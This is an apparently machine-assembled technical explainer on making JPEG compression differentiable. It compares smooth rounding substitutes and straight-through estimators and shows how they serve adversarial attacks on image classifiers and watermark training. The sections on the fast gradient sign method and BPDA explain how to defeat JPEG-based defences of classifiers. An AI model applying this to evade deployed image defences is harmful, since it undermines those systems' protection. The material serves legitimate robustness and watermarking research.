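# Differentiable approximations of JPEG and other image transformations in adversarial attacks and watermarking

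## Why gradients stop at JPEG compression

JPEG compresses photographs by discarding detail that people barely notice. It is named after the Joint Photographic Experts Group, the committee that designed it, and the standard, ITU's *Recommendation T.81* (1992), is still in force. Every major social network applies JPEG to uploaded pictures before anyone else can download them (Fardin, Alam and colleagues, *MetaCloak-JPEG*, 2026). Anyone who wants a small change to an image to last, whether a hidden watermark or an attack on an image classifier, therefore has to account for JPEG.

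Researchers usually find such changes by following gradients, but JPEG compression rounds numbers to integers. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so an optimizer has no useful gradient to follow. A differentiable JPEG is a version of the compression and decompression that passes a usable gradient from output to input. Researchers have been building such versions since at least 2017. *Learned JPEG Compression for DNN Vision* (2026), which presents a method for adapting JPEG to neural networks, still lists making JPEG differentiable as its first problem.

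### Two uses of a gradient

A classifier's training software uses the image and the correct answer to compute the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is a list of slopes, one for each pixel value. Each slope is how fast the loss rises as that value increases and the others stay fixed. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so its gradient has about 150,000 slopes. Computing the loss from the image is called the forward pass, and computing the slopes from the loss back to the image is called the backward pass, or backpropagation.

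Ordinary training computes slopes for the network's internal weights and moves the weights downhill. An attacker leaves the weights alone and moves the image uphill. The product is an adversarial example, an image changed slightly so that a model misreads it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, set two conditions: the distance between the original x and the altered x′ is small, and the classifier's answer for x′ differs from the true class. The simplest recipe is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

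x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the weights, y the correct answer and ∇ₓJ the gradient with respect to the image. The attack changes every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, with an ε no bigger than the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. With a far more visible ε of a quarter of the brightness range, a simple classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images of handwritten digits. Iterative attacks take many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time.

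Watermarking uses gradients to train networks. Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *HiDDeN*, trained two of them together. An embedder takes a picture and a string of bits and returns a picture that looks the same; an extractor takes the marked picture and reads the bits back. Between the two sits a noise layer, a stage that damages the picture during training, for instance by blurring, cropping or compressing it. Only a way of hiding bits that survives the damage brings the loss down. That loss is a sum:

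loss = L_M + λ_I · L_I + λ_G · L_G

L_M is the mean squared difference between the embedded bits and the decoded bits. L_I is the mean squared difference between the original image and the watermarked one, and L_G depends on how well a third network can detect watermarked images. The two λ factors set how much invisibility matters relative to recovering the bits accurately.

Two measures recur throughout this field. The bit error rate (BER) is the share of watermark bits that the extractor reads wrongly: three wrong bits in a message of thirty make 0.1. Guessing scores 0.5, so at 0.5 the message is gone. Zhu and colleagues report the complement, bit accuracy. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how close two images are, in decibels:

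PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

PSNR, measured in dB, is calculated from the MSE, the mean squared difference between two images' pixel values on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A higher PSNR means the images are closer. A typical difference of one level gives about 48 dB and a typical difference of five levels about 34 dB, and every loss of 3 dB doubles the squared error. In *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*, Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026) measured 39.07 dB for watermarked images carrying 64 bits and 36.12 dB for those carrying 16,384. They also warn against comparing bit error rates across papers too readily. "JPEG quality 50" does different amounts of damage in different encoders and on different images, so an error rate is hard to interpret unless the measured damage is reported with it.

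### One zero in the chain

Attacks and watermark training both run through several stages in a row. The chain rule, which *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields* (2026) calls the principle underlying automatic differentiation, gives the slope of the whole as the product of the slopes of the stages. If x passes through f, then g, then h to produce the loss L, then

dL/dx = h′ · g′ · f′

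with each slope taken at the value that reaches that stage. Slopes of 2, 0.5 and 3 multiply to 3. Put a zero in place of the 0.5 and the product is zero, however steep the other two are. For images each slope becomes a matrix, with one entry for every pair of an input and an output, but a matrix of zeros has the same effect.

A classifier's owner may compress incoming images with JPEG as a defence, hoping to remove an attacker's changes. In *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, Shin and Song write the defended classifier as C(JPEG(x, q)), where C is the original classifier, x is the input image and q is the quality setting. The attacker wants the gradient of the loss with respect to x, which requires backpropagating through JPEG.

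In watermark training, JPEG compression is part of the noise layer. The gradients of L_M must pass backwards through the extractor and then the noise layer to reach the embedder. Bistroń and Piotrowski conclude that which distortions can be used in this training depends more on whether they are differentiable than on any property of the network.

The extractor comes after JPEG, so it still receives gradients and can train on real JPEG files without any workaround. But JPEG hinders the joint training of the embedder and extractor, according to *A Brief Survey on Deep Learning Based Data Hiding* (2021). The embedder still receives gradients from L_I and L_G, which don't pass through the noise layer, but not from L_M. L_I and L_G both favour a marked picture identical to the original, so an embedder trained through real JPEG alone would drift towards hiding nothing.

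### From pixels to file and back

A codec is a pair of programs, an encoder that compresses an image and a decoder that restores it. The JPEG encoder first converts red, green and blue values into one brightness channel, Y, and two colour channels, Cb and Cr. Brightness is a weighted sum, Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, and the colour channels are similar sums plus 128. The encoder then halves the resolution of the two colour channels in each direction, because human eyes resolve colour less finely than brightness. Shin and Song do this by averaging each 2 by 2 block of pixels.

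Next the encoder cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, subtracts 128 from every value and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT). The transform rewrites the 64 pixel values as amounts of 64 fixed wave patterns, from a flat patch to the finest chequerboard:

F(u, v) = ¼ · α(u) · α(v) · Σᵢ Σⱼ f(i, j) · cos((2i+1)uπ/16) · cos((2j+1)vπ/16)

Here f(i, j) is the pixel in row i and column j, and u and v, which run from 0 to 7, give the vertical and horizontal frequency. The factor α is 1/√2 at frequency zero and 1 elsewhere. Each F(u, v) is a DCT coefficient, the amount of one spatial frequency in the block. The transform itself loses no information, because its inverse recovers the 64 pixels.

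The next step, quantization, is the main lossy one. The encoder divides each coefficient by its own entry in a table of 64 divisors and rounds the result to the nearest integer. The standard (ISO/IEC, 1993) prescribes no default table, but many encoders start from the same example tables and scale them by a quality factor. The user sets this factor from about 1 to 100, and lower values compress more. In the brightness table that Shin and Song print, the entry is 16 for the lowest frequency and 99 for the highest. Any coefficient smaller than half its entry becomes zero, so broad shading needs an amplitude of 8 to be recorded in the file, while the finest texture needs about 50.

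Finally, the encoder compresses the integers losslessly. It reads them in a zigzag from low to high frequency, which gathers the zeros into long runs. It then replaces each run with a count and gives common symbols short codes. The decoder works through all the steps in reverse order, recovering the integers, multiplying them by the table entries, inverting the DCT, enlarging the colour channels by interpolation and converting the result to red, green and blue.

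| Stage | What happens to the numbers | Usable derivative? |
|---|---|---|
| Colour conversion | Weighted sums of R, G and B, plus a constant | Yes: the weights |
| Halving of colour resolution | Average of four neighbours | Yes: ¼ for each |
| Shift and DCT | Subtraction of 128, then weighted sums of 64 pixels | Yes: the cosine weights |
| Division by table entry Q | c becomes c/Q | Yes: 1/Q |
| Rounding | Nearest integer | **No: zero almost everywhere** |
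| Lossless coding and decoding | The same integers come back | Not needed: together they change nothing |
| Multiplication by table entry Q | n becomes n · Q | Yes: Q |
| Inverse DCT and shift | Weighted sums of 64 coefficients, then addition of 128 | Yes: the cosine weights |
| Enlargement of colour channels | Weighted averages of neighbours | Yes: the weights |
| Conversion back to RGB | Weighted sums of Y, Cb and Cr, plus a constant | Yes: the weights |

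Almost every step here is a weighted sum, which *The Rate-Distortion-Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) describes as a matrix multiplication, and the slope of a weighted sum with respect to each input is that input's weight. Real codecs also round and clip in a few smaller places, such as when they scale the quantization table or limit output pixels to 0 to 255.

Lossless coding can be left out of the gradient calculation because the decoder recovers exactly the integers that the encoder had. Coding followed by decoding is therefore the identity function, with a slope of one, even though the variable-length codes in between are not differentiable. Shin and Song omit this step as irrelevant to their purposes, as does *FaceGuard* (2021), a scheme for detecting deepfakes. The step matters only when the gradient of the file size is needed. Reich (2023) needed a separate model for that in *Deep Image Codec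 Control for Vision Models*, a thesis on choosing JPEG settings automatically.

### One coefficient through the rounding step

If a DCT coefficient is 37 and its quantization table entry is 16, the encoder computes 37/16 = 2.3125 and rounds it to 2. The decoder multiplies 2 by 16 and returns 32. If the coefficient increases to 38, the quotient is 2.375, which also rounds to 2, so the decoder still returns 32.

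The same holds for every coefficient between 24 and 40: all of them come back as 32. At 40 the quotient reaches 2.5, a half-integer, and the output jumps from 32 to 48. Plotted against the input, the output is a staircase with treads 16 wide and risers 16 high. On a tread the slope is zero, and at a riser there is no slope. For the three operations together the chain rule gives

(1/16) · 0 · 16 = 0

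and since every path from the output pixels to the input pixels crosses a rounding step, the gradient of the whole codec is zero too. Strictly speaking, a real codec maps whole numbers to whole numbers and has no derivative of any kind. Reich therefore first extends each operation to real numbers, and finds a gradient that is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

Rounding stops gradients because its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it has no derivative. The usual label, "non-differentiable", is a little misleading because it points to the jumps, and a missing derivative at an isolated point rarely matters. Many neural networks contain the function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and passes positive ones unchanged. ReLU has a kink at zero and so no derivative there, yet these networks train well.

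Fardin and colleagues checked this in software, as part of a system that alters portraits to spoil deepfakes made from them. The gradient through standard JPEG was exactly zero at every pixel. When they treated rounding as having a slope of one, on the backward pass only, every pixel received a non-zero gradient at quality factors of 50, 75 and 90. Their proof of concept used only four images, but the zero gradient follows from the arithmetic, so a larger sample isn't needed to establish it. With a zero gradient, the fast gradient sign method doesn't change the image at all, because the sign of zero is zero.

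Small changes to an image can still alter JPEG's output, even where the gradient is zero. A gradient describes the effect of vanishingly small changes, but an attacker makes finite ones. Fardin and colleagues, for example, allow each pixel to move by 8 levels out of 255. Raising all 64 pixels of a brightness block by 8 levels increases the lowest-frequency coefficient by 64. A coefficient of 37 becomes 101, the quotient becomes 6.3125, and the decoder returns 96 instead of 32. The output also rises by 64, so the average slope over that distance is one, although the local slope is zero. Athalye and colleagues call gradients shattered when a non-differentiable operation makes them nonexistent or incorrect, and they warn that a defence relying on such gradients only appears robust.

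### What a substitute has to get right

A surrogate is a function that replaces a non-differentiable operation in the forward pass, the backward pass or both. A JPEG surrogate's output should be close to the real codec's, and its gradient should point towards changes to the image that also work with the real codec.

True rounding gives the correct output but a useless gradient. Leaving the rounding out gives a slope of one everywhere, but then the coefficient of 37 stays 37 and nothing is quantized. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (2026), a pair of software libraries for such problems, lists three requirements for what it calls a soft surrogate: it must be differentiable almost everywhere, avoid long stretches of zero slope, and approach the original function as a softening parameter shrinks to zero. For rounding, the last two requirements conflict, because the more closely a smooth curve follows the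 steps of the rounding function, the flatter it becomes between jumps. Smooth rounding functions differ mainly in how they balance the two.

Suppose an embedder is trained without rounding and signals a 0 by leaving a coefficient at 37 and a 1 by raising it to 39. The extractor can tell the two values apart, so the bit error rate falls during training. Real JPEG compression turns both values into 32, and the bit is lost. *Lossy Image Compression with Compressive Autoencoders* (2017) describes the same risk for networks that compress images. If a smooth function replaces rounding completely, the decoding network may learn to invert it and recover information that rounding should remove. The paper therefore keeps true rounding in the forward pass and replaces only its derivative.

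Athalye and colleagues found something similar in attacks. Using the substitute in both the forward and backward passes was many times less effective than using it only in the backward pass, and in one case it did not work at all. The two defences they cite for this did not rely on JPEG, so the result applies to JPEG only by analogy.

Matching JPEG's output exactly does not guarantee informative gradients either. Reich describes a method that runs the real codec, takes the difference between the compressed picture and the original, and adds that difference to the original as if it were fixed noise. The output matches real JPEG exactly, but the gradients through this stage are the same as if it did nothing. They do not change with the quality setting, or between a quantization table entry of 16 and one of 99. They can still be useful, but they carry no information about which frequencies JPEG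 will erase.

Closeness to real JPEG and usefulness of the gradient also have to be checked differently. To check closeness, researchers can compress the same picture with a real codec and compute the PSNR between the two results. They have no such reference for the gradient, because the true gradient is zero and a faithful copy of it would be useless. The gradient's size is also a poor guide to its usefulness. Fardin and colleagues report gradient norms between 10⁴ and 10⁹ through their substitute, which shows that the gradient isn't zero but not that it points in a useful direction. Researchers therefore judge a gradient by the results of optimizing with it. Shin and Song computed their attacks through an approximation, then passed the resulting images through TensorFlow's ordinary JPEG encoder and decoder before testing them on a classifier. Reich et al. (2024), in *Differentiable JPEG*,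 evaluate the two separately, using PSNR against a reference codec for the output and the strength of adversarial attacks for the gradient.

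## Replacing rounding with a smooth function

One way to get a gradient through JPEG is to replace the rounding step with a function r(x) that roughly follows the rounding staircase but has a slope. Here x is c/Q, a DCT coefficient divided by its quantization table entry. The other steps stay the same, and r is used in both the forward and the backward pass. The encoder divides by Q and the decoder multiplies by it, so the slope of the decoded coefficient with respect to the original is r′(x). For the coefficient of 37 with an entry of 16, x is 2.3125, where the slopes of the substitutes below range from −0.35 to 1.38.

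### The cubic

Shin and Song introduced a form that several later projects copied:

r(x) = round(x) + (x − round(x))³

r′(x) = 3 · (x − round(x))²

Between jumps, round(x) is constant, so only the cubed term has a slope. BasicSR, a public toolkit for image restoration, implements the function in one line of code. The underlying software already assigns round(x) a slope of zero, so it differentiates only the cubed term.

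For 2.3125, the distance to the nearest integer is 0.3125, and its cube is about 0.031. The cubic therefore returns 2.031, which decodes to 32.49, close to the 32 that true rounding gives. The slope there is 3 · 0.3125² = 0.293. Across all inputs, the slope ranges from zero at integers to 0.75 at half-integers. The output differs from true rounding by at most 0.125, which occurs at half-integers.

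The cubic isn't strictly smooth. Just below 2.5 it returns 2.125, and just above 2.5 it returns 2.875. Three quarters of each step is a jump that adds nothing to the gradient, so the slope averages only 0.25. The overall size of a gradient rarely matters, since an optimizer can take larger steps or, like the fast gradient sign method, ignore size. Differences in slope between coefficients matter more.

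Fine texture usually produces small coefficients, which JPEG divides by large quantization table entries. With an entry of 99, a coefficient of 10 gives a quotient of 0.10 and a slope of 0.03, while a coefficient of 40 gives a quotient of 0.40 and a slope of 0.49. The cubic therefore shrinks the gradient for small high-frequency changes that JPEG would erase, and passes more of it where a modest increase would take the coefficient over the rounding threshold.

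The zero slope at integers can also be a drawback. If a picture has already gone through JPEG with the same quantization table, its coefficients are close to integer multiples of the table's entries, and the cubic passes almost no gradient. Resizing the picture breaks that alignment.

*The Rate-Distortion-Accuracy Tradeoff* reuses the cubic unchanged to tune quantization tables. Reich also tests a linear form:

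r(x) = round(x) + 0.1 · (x − round(x))

At 2.3125, this approximation returns 2.031, the same as the cubic to three decimals. But its slope is 0.1 everywhere, so the gradient is the same for a coefficient that JPEG is about to erase as for one near the next jump.

*StegaStamp* (2019), which hides links in printed photographs, credits Shin and Song for a formula that differs from theirs. Its formula cubes x when |x| is below 0.5 and leaves x unchanged otherwise. This approximates how JPEG rounds small coefficients to zero, but not how it rounds larger ones. For example, 2.3125 stays 2.3125, with a slope of 1, and the decoder returns 37. An embedder trained this way could still hide bits in differences that real JPEG rounds away.

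### Adding up sine waves

The difference between x and round(x) is a sawtooth that repeats at every integer, and a sum of sine waves can approximate any such repeating shape. Xing, Qian and Chen (2021), in *Invertible Image Signal Processing*, used this to build a rounding function from a truncated Fourier series:

r(x) = x − Σₖ (−1)ᵏ⁺¹ · sin(2πkx) / (kπ), for k = 1 to K

One method for recovering a camera's raw sensor data from its JPEG files trains a network through a simulated codec that replaces rounding with a Fourier series of K = 10 terms. Using more terms approximates true rounding more closely but takes longer to compute. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) later presented cubic and Fourier approximations as two ways to make rounding differentiable. *Raw-JPEG Adapter* (2025), a method for storing raw images as JPEGs, also describes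 a truncated Fourier series for this purpose.

With ten terms, the Fourier series maps 2.3125 to 2.026, and the decoder returns 32.42. The cubic gave 32.49, so the two nearly agree in the forward pass. But the slope of the series at this point is about −0.35, while the cubic's is 0.293. To increase the decoded coefficient, an attacker would raise the 37 when using the cubic but lower it when using the series. Raising it is correct for real JPEG, because the output jumps from 32 to 48 when the coefficient reaches 40.

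The negative slope follows from differentiating the series. Each sine term contributes a cosine:

r′(x) = 1 + 2 · Σₖ (−1)ᵏ · cos(2πkx)

Let u = x − ½, the distance from a half-integer. Then (−1)ᵏ · cos(2πkx) equals cos(2πku), and the alternating signs disappear. Now multiply both sides by sin(πu) and use the identity

2 · sin(πu) · cos(2πku) = sin((2k+1)πu) − sin((2k−1)πu)

In the sum, each term cancels part of the next and only the last sine survives. For K = 10 this gives

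r′(x) = sin(21π(x − ½)) / sin(π(x − ½))

At a half-integer, both sines go to zero and their ratio, the slope, tends to 21. Away from that point, the numerator changes sign every 1/21 of a unit, so the slope is negative over 10/21 of the range, or about 48%. Close to each jump, it falls to about −4.6. With a table entry of 16, the slope changes sign each time the coefficient moves by about 0.76. For example, the slope is −0.35 at a coefficient of 37 and 2.41 at 38.

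Adding more terms doesn't fix this. The numerator swings between −1 and 1, and the denominator doesn't depend on K, so extra terms make the slope oscillate faster but no less widely on the flat parts of the steps. For an input of 2.3125, an eleventh term lowers the output to 2.015, closer to the true value of 2, but changes the slope from −0.35 to +1.50. As K grows, the output converges to true rounding, but the slope doesn't converge. The series also overshoots each step by about 9% of its height, and more terms move the overshoot closer to the jump without removing it.

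Reich calls the Fourier form "highly non-monotonic" and blames this for the weak attacks it produced in the thesis's tests. Yet Xing and colleagues successfully used it to train a system that recovers sensor data from JPEG images. On photographs from one camera, simulating JPEG during training raised the accuracy of the recovered data from 45.73 dB to 48.57 dB, tested on real JPEG files at quality 90.

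A likely reason is averaging. The slope of the series swings, but it averages exactly one over each unit of input. Training a network combines gradients from many images, whose coefficients fall at different points in these swings, so the wrong signs partly cancel. An attack on a single image has far fewer coefficients to average over, and repeated updates may leave many of them where the slope has the wrong sign.

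### One sine wave instead of ten

Korus and Memon had tried a series with five terms before Xing and colleagues published theirs. In *Content Authentication for Neural Imaging Pipelines* (2018), they trained a camera's image processing together with a detector of manipulated photographs, with simulated JPEG in between. They settled on a single sine wave because it was smoother and simpler:

r(x) = x − sin(2πx) / (2π)

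r′(x) = 1 − cos(2πx)

The function x − sin(2πx)/(2π) subtracts half of the first term in the Fourier series for the rounding error, x − round(x). Subtracting the whole term, sin(2πx)/π, would make the slope −1 at every integer. With half the term, the slope is never negative, ranging from 0 at integers to 2 at half-integers, and the curve has no jumps.

However, the function rounds only weakly. It maps 2.3125 to 2.165, and the decoder returns 34.65, about halfway between the original 37 and the 32 that true rounding gives. If quotients are spread evenly between integers, true rounding moves them by a mean squared distance of 1/12. The single sine wave moves them by 1/(8π²), only 15% as much, and the cubic by 73% as much. Consistent with this, Korus and Memon (2019) report in *Neural Imaging Pipelines* that their simulated quality 50 corresponds to about quality 80 in the standard codec, judged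 by PSNR. A network trained only on the simulation would therefore be trained on milder compression than the quality setting suggests.

### Steepness

S-shaped curves make the trade-off easier to see because a single number controls how steep they are. Reich compares two, the sigmoid σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and the hyperbolic tangent. The thesis prints both with misplaced floor terms. The forms that produce a staircase are

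sigmoid: r(x) = ⌊x⌋ + σ(60 · (x − ⌊x⌋ − ½))

tanh: r(x) = ⌊x⌋ + ½ + ½ · tanh(5 · (x − ⌊x⌋ − ½))

where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down. Their slopes are 60 · σ · (1 − σ) and 2.5 · (1 − tanh²), with σ and tanh taken at the same arguments as above. *Learned JPEG Compression for DNN Vision* traces the tanh approach to AutoJPEG, a 2022 system for adapting JPEG to neural networks. Reich notes that this system uses the tanh curve only for the backward pass.

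Both curves are sigmoids, because ½ + ½ · tanh(t) equals σ(2t). Reich's tanh step has a steepness of 10, compared with 60 for the other curve. For an input of 2.3125, Reich's curve returns 2.133 with a slope of 1.15. The steeper curve rounds almost perfectly, returning 2.00001 with a slope of 0.0008.

A continuous approximation of rounding has to rise by one over each unit of input, so its slope averages one. If it never decreases, making it flatter between the jumps makes it steeper at them. The sigmoid with steepness 60 has a slope of 15 at half-integers and below 0.01 across about 70% of the range. Its gradient therefore mostly reflects which coefficients happen to lie near a jump, since it is very large for those few and almost zero for the rest.

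The cubic and the linear form avoid this constraint by keeping a jump. Most of their rise happens at the jump, which the gradient does not include, so they can stay close to true rounding without a steep slope anywhere. The Fourier series avoids the constraint by decreasing in some places as well as increasing in others.

| Function | Value at 2.3125 | After multiplying by 16 | Slope at 2.3125 | Slope at integers | Slope next to half-integers |
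|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rounding | 2 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear, slope 0.1 | 2.031 | 32.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Cubic | 2.031 | 32.49 | 0.293 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Fourier, ten terms | 2.026 | 32.42 | −0.35 | 1 | 21 |
| Single sine wave | 2.165 | 34.65 | 1.38 | 0 | 2 |
| Tanh, steepness 5 | 2.133 | 34.13 | 1.15 | 0.07 | 2.5 |
| Sigmoid, steepness 60 | 2.00001 | 32.0002 | 0.0008 | almost 0 | 15 |

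Reich found that the cubic gave the best overall results in both directions, and suggests that it balances closeness to true rounding, a slope that is never negative, and a gradient of moderate size.

### Averaging over neighbouring levels

Soft quantizers start from probabilities. Salamah, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning*, consider every value the decoder could return for a coefficient z, which are the whole multiples iq of the table entry q. Each of these levels gets a weight that falls with its squared distance from z:

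P(iq | z) = exp(−α(z − iq)²) / Σⱼ exp(−α(z − jq)²)

The weights add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of the levels. A large α puts nearly all the weight on the nearest level, so the average approaches true rounding. The slope with respect to z has a compact form:

slope = 2α · (variance of the levels under these weights)

The slope is large near a half-integer, where two levels share the weight and the variance is large, and almost zero near an integer, where one level has almost all the weight.

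This is close to a curve already in the table. With q = 1 and α = 5, 2.3125 becomes 2.133 with a slope of 1.16. With only the two nearest levels, the formula is exactly the tanh step with steepness 5. Adding more levels makes little difference at that setting, so Salamah and colleagues keep only the five nearest. That cut the time to classify an image with ResNet-18, a standard classifier, from 18.9 to 7.4 milliseconds, compared with 5.5 milliseconds without the JPEG layer.

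JPEG-DL, a system by Salamah and colleagues, places a JPEG layer with trainable quantization tables in front of a classifier and trains the two together to improve recognition of ordinary photographs. On a set of flower photographs, accuracy rose from 51.3% to 72.2% with one network. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, it rose by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. Across four smaller datasets and two networks, the soft quantizer raised accuracy by 1.9 to 20.9 points, while the cubic, used in its place, changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points in either direction.

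The soft quantizer stays in the finished classifier and never has to match a real encoder, so those results don't make it a better model of JPEG. The shape of its curve depends on αq², since α multiplies a squared distance in the coefficient's own units. For ImageNet, Salamah and colleagues hold αq² at 0.7 to keep the training of the tables stable. At that value the layer barely quantizes, because the weights spread over so many levels that the weighted average of the levels is almost exactly z. A quotient of 2.3125 comes back as 2.3125 to four decimals if all levels count, and as about 2.305 if only the nearest five do.

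*Learned JPEG Compression for DNN Vision* presents J4D, which uses the same quantizer to find tables that give small files and high recognition accuracy. To estimate file size, J4D averages the quantizer's probabilities over all the blocks in an image. This gives the expected distribution of levels at each frequency, and the entropy of that distribution estimates how many bits the lossless coding will need. Unlike JPEG-DL, J4D produces real files. It uses the soft average only in training, and the encoder then picks one level at random according to the probabilities. On a dataset of bird photographs, J4D reduced file size by up to 80% compared with default JPEG at equal accuracy.

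J4D fixes α at 100. A smaller value would make the random encoder send more coefficients to distant levels, increasing both the error and the file size. But at α = 100 the curve is extremely steep halfway between levels and almost flat elsewhere. Even with the smallest quantization table entry, q = 1, the slope at a quotient of 2.3125 is about 10⁻¹⁴.

Such a curve is acceptable in J4D because the method uses the slope with respect to the table entry q and keeps the image fixed. When q is near 16, a coefficient of 37 is restored as 2q, so its slope with respect to q is 2, even with true rounding. That slope is zero only for coefficients that round to zero, although the paper describes it as zero. An attacker or a watermark embedder changes the image and so needs the slope with respect to z, which does disappear.

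The averaging formula still carries over to attacks and watermarks, as long as α changes with the table entry q. With α = 5 and q = 16, αq² is 1,280, and the slope is 640 at a coefficient of 40 but practically zero at 37. Keeping αq² at 5 requires an α of about 0.02 for this entry. The curve then has the same gentle tanh shape for every frequency, and returns about 34 for the coefficient of 37.

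## Using the real codec forwards and a substitute gradient backwards

Smooth approximations of rounding produce a slightly inaccurate image, and a watermark embedder can learn to hide bits in the error. To avoid this, researchers often use true rounding in the forward pass and a substitute gradient in the backward pass.

The simplest substitute gradient treats the slope of the rounding step as 1. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, studied neurons that output either 0 or 1, a step whose slope is zero, like that of rounding. One of their four remedies copies the gradient from the neuron's output to its input, as if the step were not there. They named it the straight-through estimator (STE) and presented it as a heuristic. *MuProp* (2015) calls it biased but low in variance, meaning that its average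 differs from the true gradient but it varies little between random samples. In JPEG the true gradient is zero, so any useful estimate has to be biased.

Athalye and colleagues brought the STE to adversarial attacks and generalised it as backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real operation on the forward pass and replaces it on the backward pass with any differentiable function that returns similar values. The STE is the special case where that function is the identity. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients.

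### Three constructions

Researchers have applied this idea to JPEG in three ways, and the name "STE" can refer to any of them. In the code below, `stop_gradient(v)` returns v but makes the software treat it as a constant in the backward pass. As before, c is a DCT coefficient and Q its quantization table entry.

The rounding-only STE changes one line of an ordinary JPEG pipeline. Fardin and colleagues use this form:

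```
q = c / Q
r = q + stop_gradient(round(q) - q)    # value round(q), slope 1
c_out = r * Q
```

The whole-codec STE works on pixels and can use any existing encoder and decoder. Zhang, Karjauv and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Data Hiding Against (JPEG) Compression*, introduced it as a "pseudo-differentiable" method:

```
y = real_jpeg(x)
x_out = x + stop_gradient(y - x)       # value y, slope 1
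```

This is the fixed-noise method described earlier, with y − x as the compression error. Adding that error to x gives the gradient a path from output to input that bypasses the codec, though Zhang and colleagues concede that the operation looks meaningless because the result is just y.

The smooth-slope method rounds properly forwards and uses the derivative of a smooth function backwards. *Lossy Image Compression with Compressive Autoencoders* proposed it for neural compression, and Reich applies it to JPEG with the cubic:

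```
q = c / Q
s = round(q) + (q - round(q))**3
r = s + stop_gradient(round(q) - s)    # value round(q), slope 3*(q - round(q))**2
c_out = r * Q
```

For a coefficient of 37 and a table entry of 16, both coefficient-level versions return exactly 32. The slope is 1 with the rounding-only STE and 0.293 with the cubic's derivative. Reich treats JPEG's other discrete steps the same way, including the rounding down of table entries and the clipping of pixels.

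*FaceGuard* uses a different slope, the ratio of the rounded value to the original. At a quotient of 2.3125, the slope is 2/2.3125, or 0.86. Any quotient that rounds to zero gets a slope of zero, even 0.49, where the cubic's slope is 0.72. FaceGuard's embedder therefore receives no gradient for strengthening a coefficient that JPEG currently erases, however close it is to the rounding threshold.

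### Why the steps cancel

The rounding-only STE appears to send the gradient through all of JPEG. In the simplest case, though, the steps on either side of the rounding cancel. Let C be the matrix that converts the colours, D the matrix that applies the DCT to every block, and S the diagonal matrix that divides each coefficient by its table entry. Constants such as the 128 have no effect on slopes. If the codec keeps colour at full resolution and clips nothing, the decoder applies the inverses in reverse order. With a slope of one for rounding, the chain rule gives

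J = C⁻¹ · D⁻¹ · S⁻¹ · I · S · D · C = I

where J is the matrix of slopes from input pixels to output pixels and I is the identity matrix. Multiplication by the table cancels division by it, then the inverse DCT cancels the DCT, and the two colour conversions cancel last. The gradient with respect to the image is therefore

∇ₓL(JPEG(x)) = ∇L evaluated at JPEG(x)

This is exactly what the whole-codec STE computes. The quantization table entries no longer appear, so the backward pass is the same at every quality setting and for every frequency.

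The smooth-slope method replaces the I in the middle with a diagonal matrix of slopes, one for each coefficient. S⁻¹ and S still cancel because diagonal matrices commute, but the DCT and its inverse no longer cancel. The backward pass splits the gradient into frequencies, scales each by its slope and recombines them.

The JPEG pipeline used by Fardin and colleagues has no colour subsampling, so apart from any clipping, its backward pass is the identity and gives the same result as skipping JPEG. This undercuts their explanation that the gradient flow through the JPEG layer gives the optimizer information about which frequency bands survive. The identity also leaves a gradient's size unchanged, so the large gradient norms they report must come from the network that follows the codec.

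Only the forward pass reflects whether a change survives compression, because the optimizer evaluates the loss on the compressed image. Suppose an attack would benefit from raising a coefficient of 10 whose quantization table entry is 99. The decoder returns 0 until the coefficient reaches 49.5. Below that point, the rounding-only STE still gives the coefficient full weight, although raising it has no effect on the compressed image. The smooth-slope method would instead favour coefficients closer to a rounding threshold.

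The wasted effort matters because attackers can change each pixel by only a limited amount. If that limit is 8 levels, an attacker who uses all of it on the finest brightness texture in a block can shift its coefficient by about 53. That is barely enough to cross a threshold of 49.5, and it leaves almost no room to change the other 63 frequencies.

### When colour loses resolution

Most JPEG files store colour at reduced resolution, which breaks the cancellation. Averaging each 2 by 2 block of a colour channel turns four numbers into one, and no enlargement can recover the original four. If A is the averaging matrix and U is the enlargement matrix, the matrix of slopes is still I for brightness but becomes U · A for Cb and Cr.

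In the backward pass, the transpose of A gives all four pixels in a block the same colour gradient. If the decoder enlarges by copying, that gradient is the average of the four output gradients. For example, gradients of 4, −2, −2 and 0 average to zero, so none of the four pixels receives any colour gradient. *The Rate-Distortion-Accuracy Tradeoff* averages in the same way but enlarges by bilinear interpolation, so the gradient is usually an average over a 4 by 4 area, with more weight on the central block.

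The same mixing appears in red, green and blue. Raising the red value of one pixel by 10 levels raises its Y by 2.99 and its Cr by 5. At full colour resolution, the decoder recovers the 10-level increase. If the encoder instead averages Cr over four pixels and the decoder copies the average to each, Cr rises by 1.25 in all four. Red then rises by 4.7 in the original pixel and by 1.8 in each of the other three. Green and blue also rise by 2.2 in the original pixel, so the change there is now largely in brightness.

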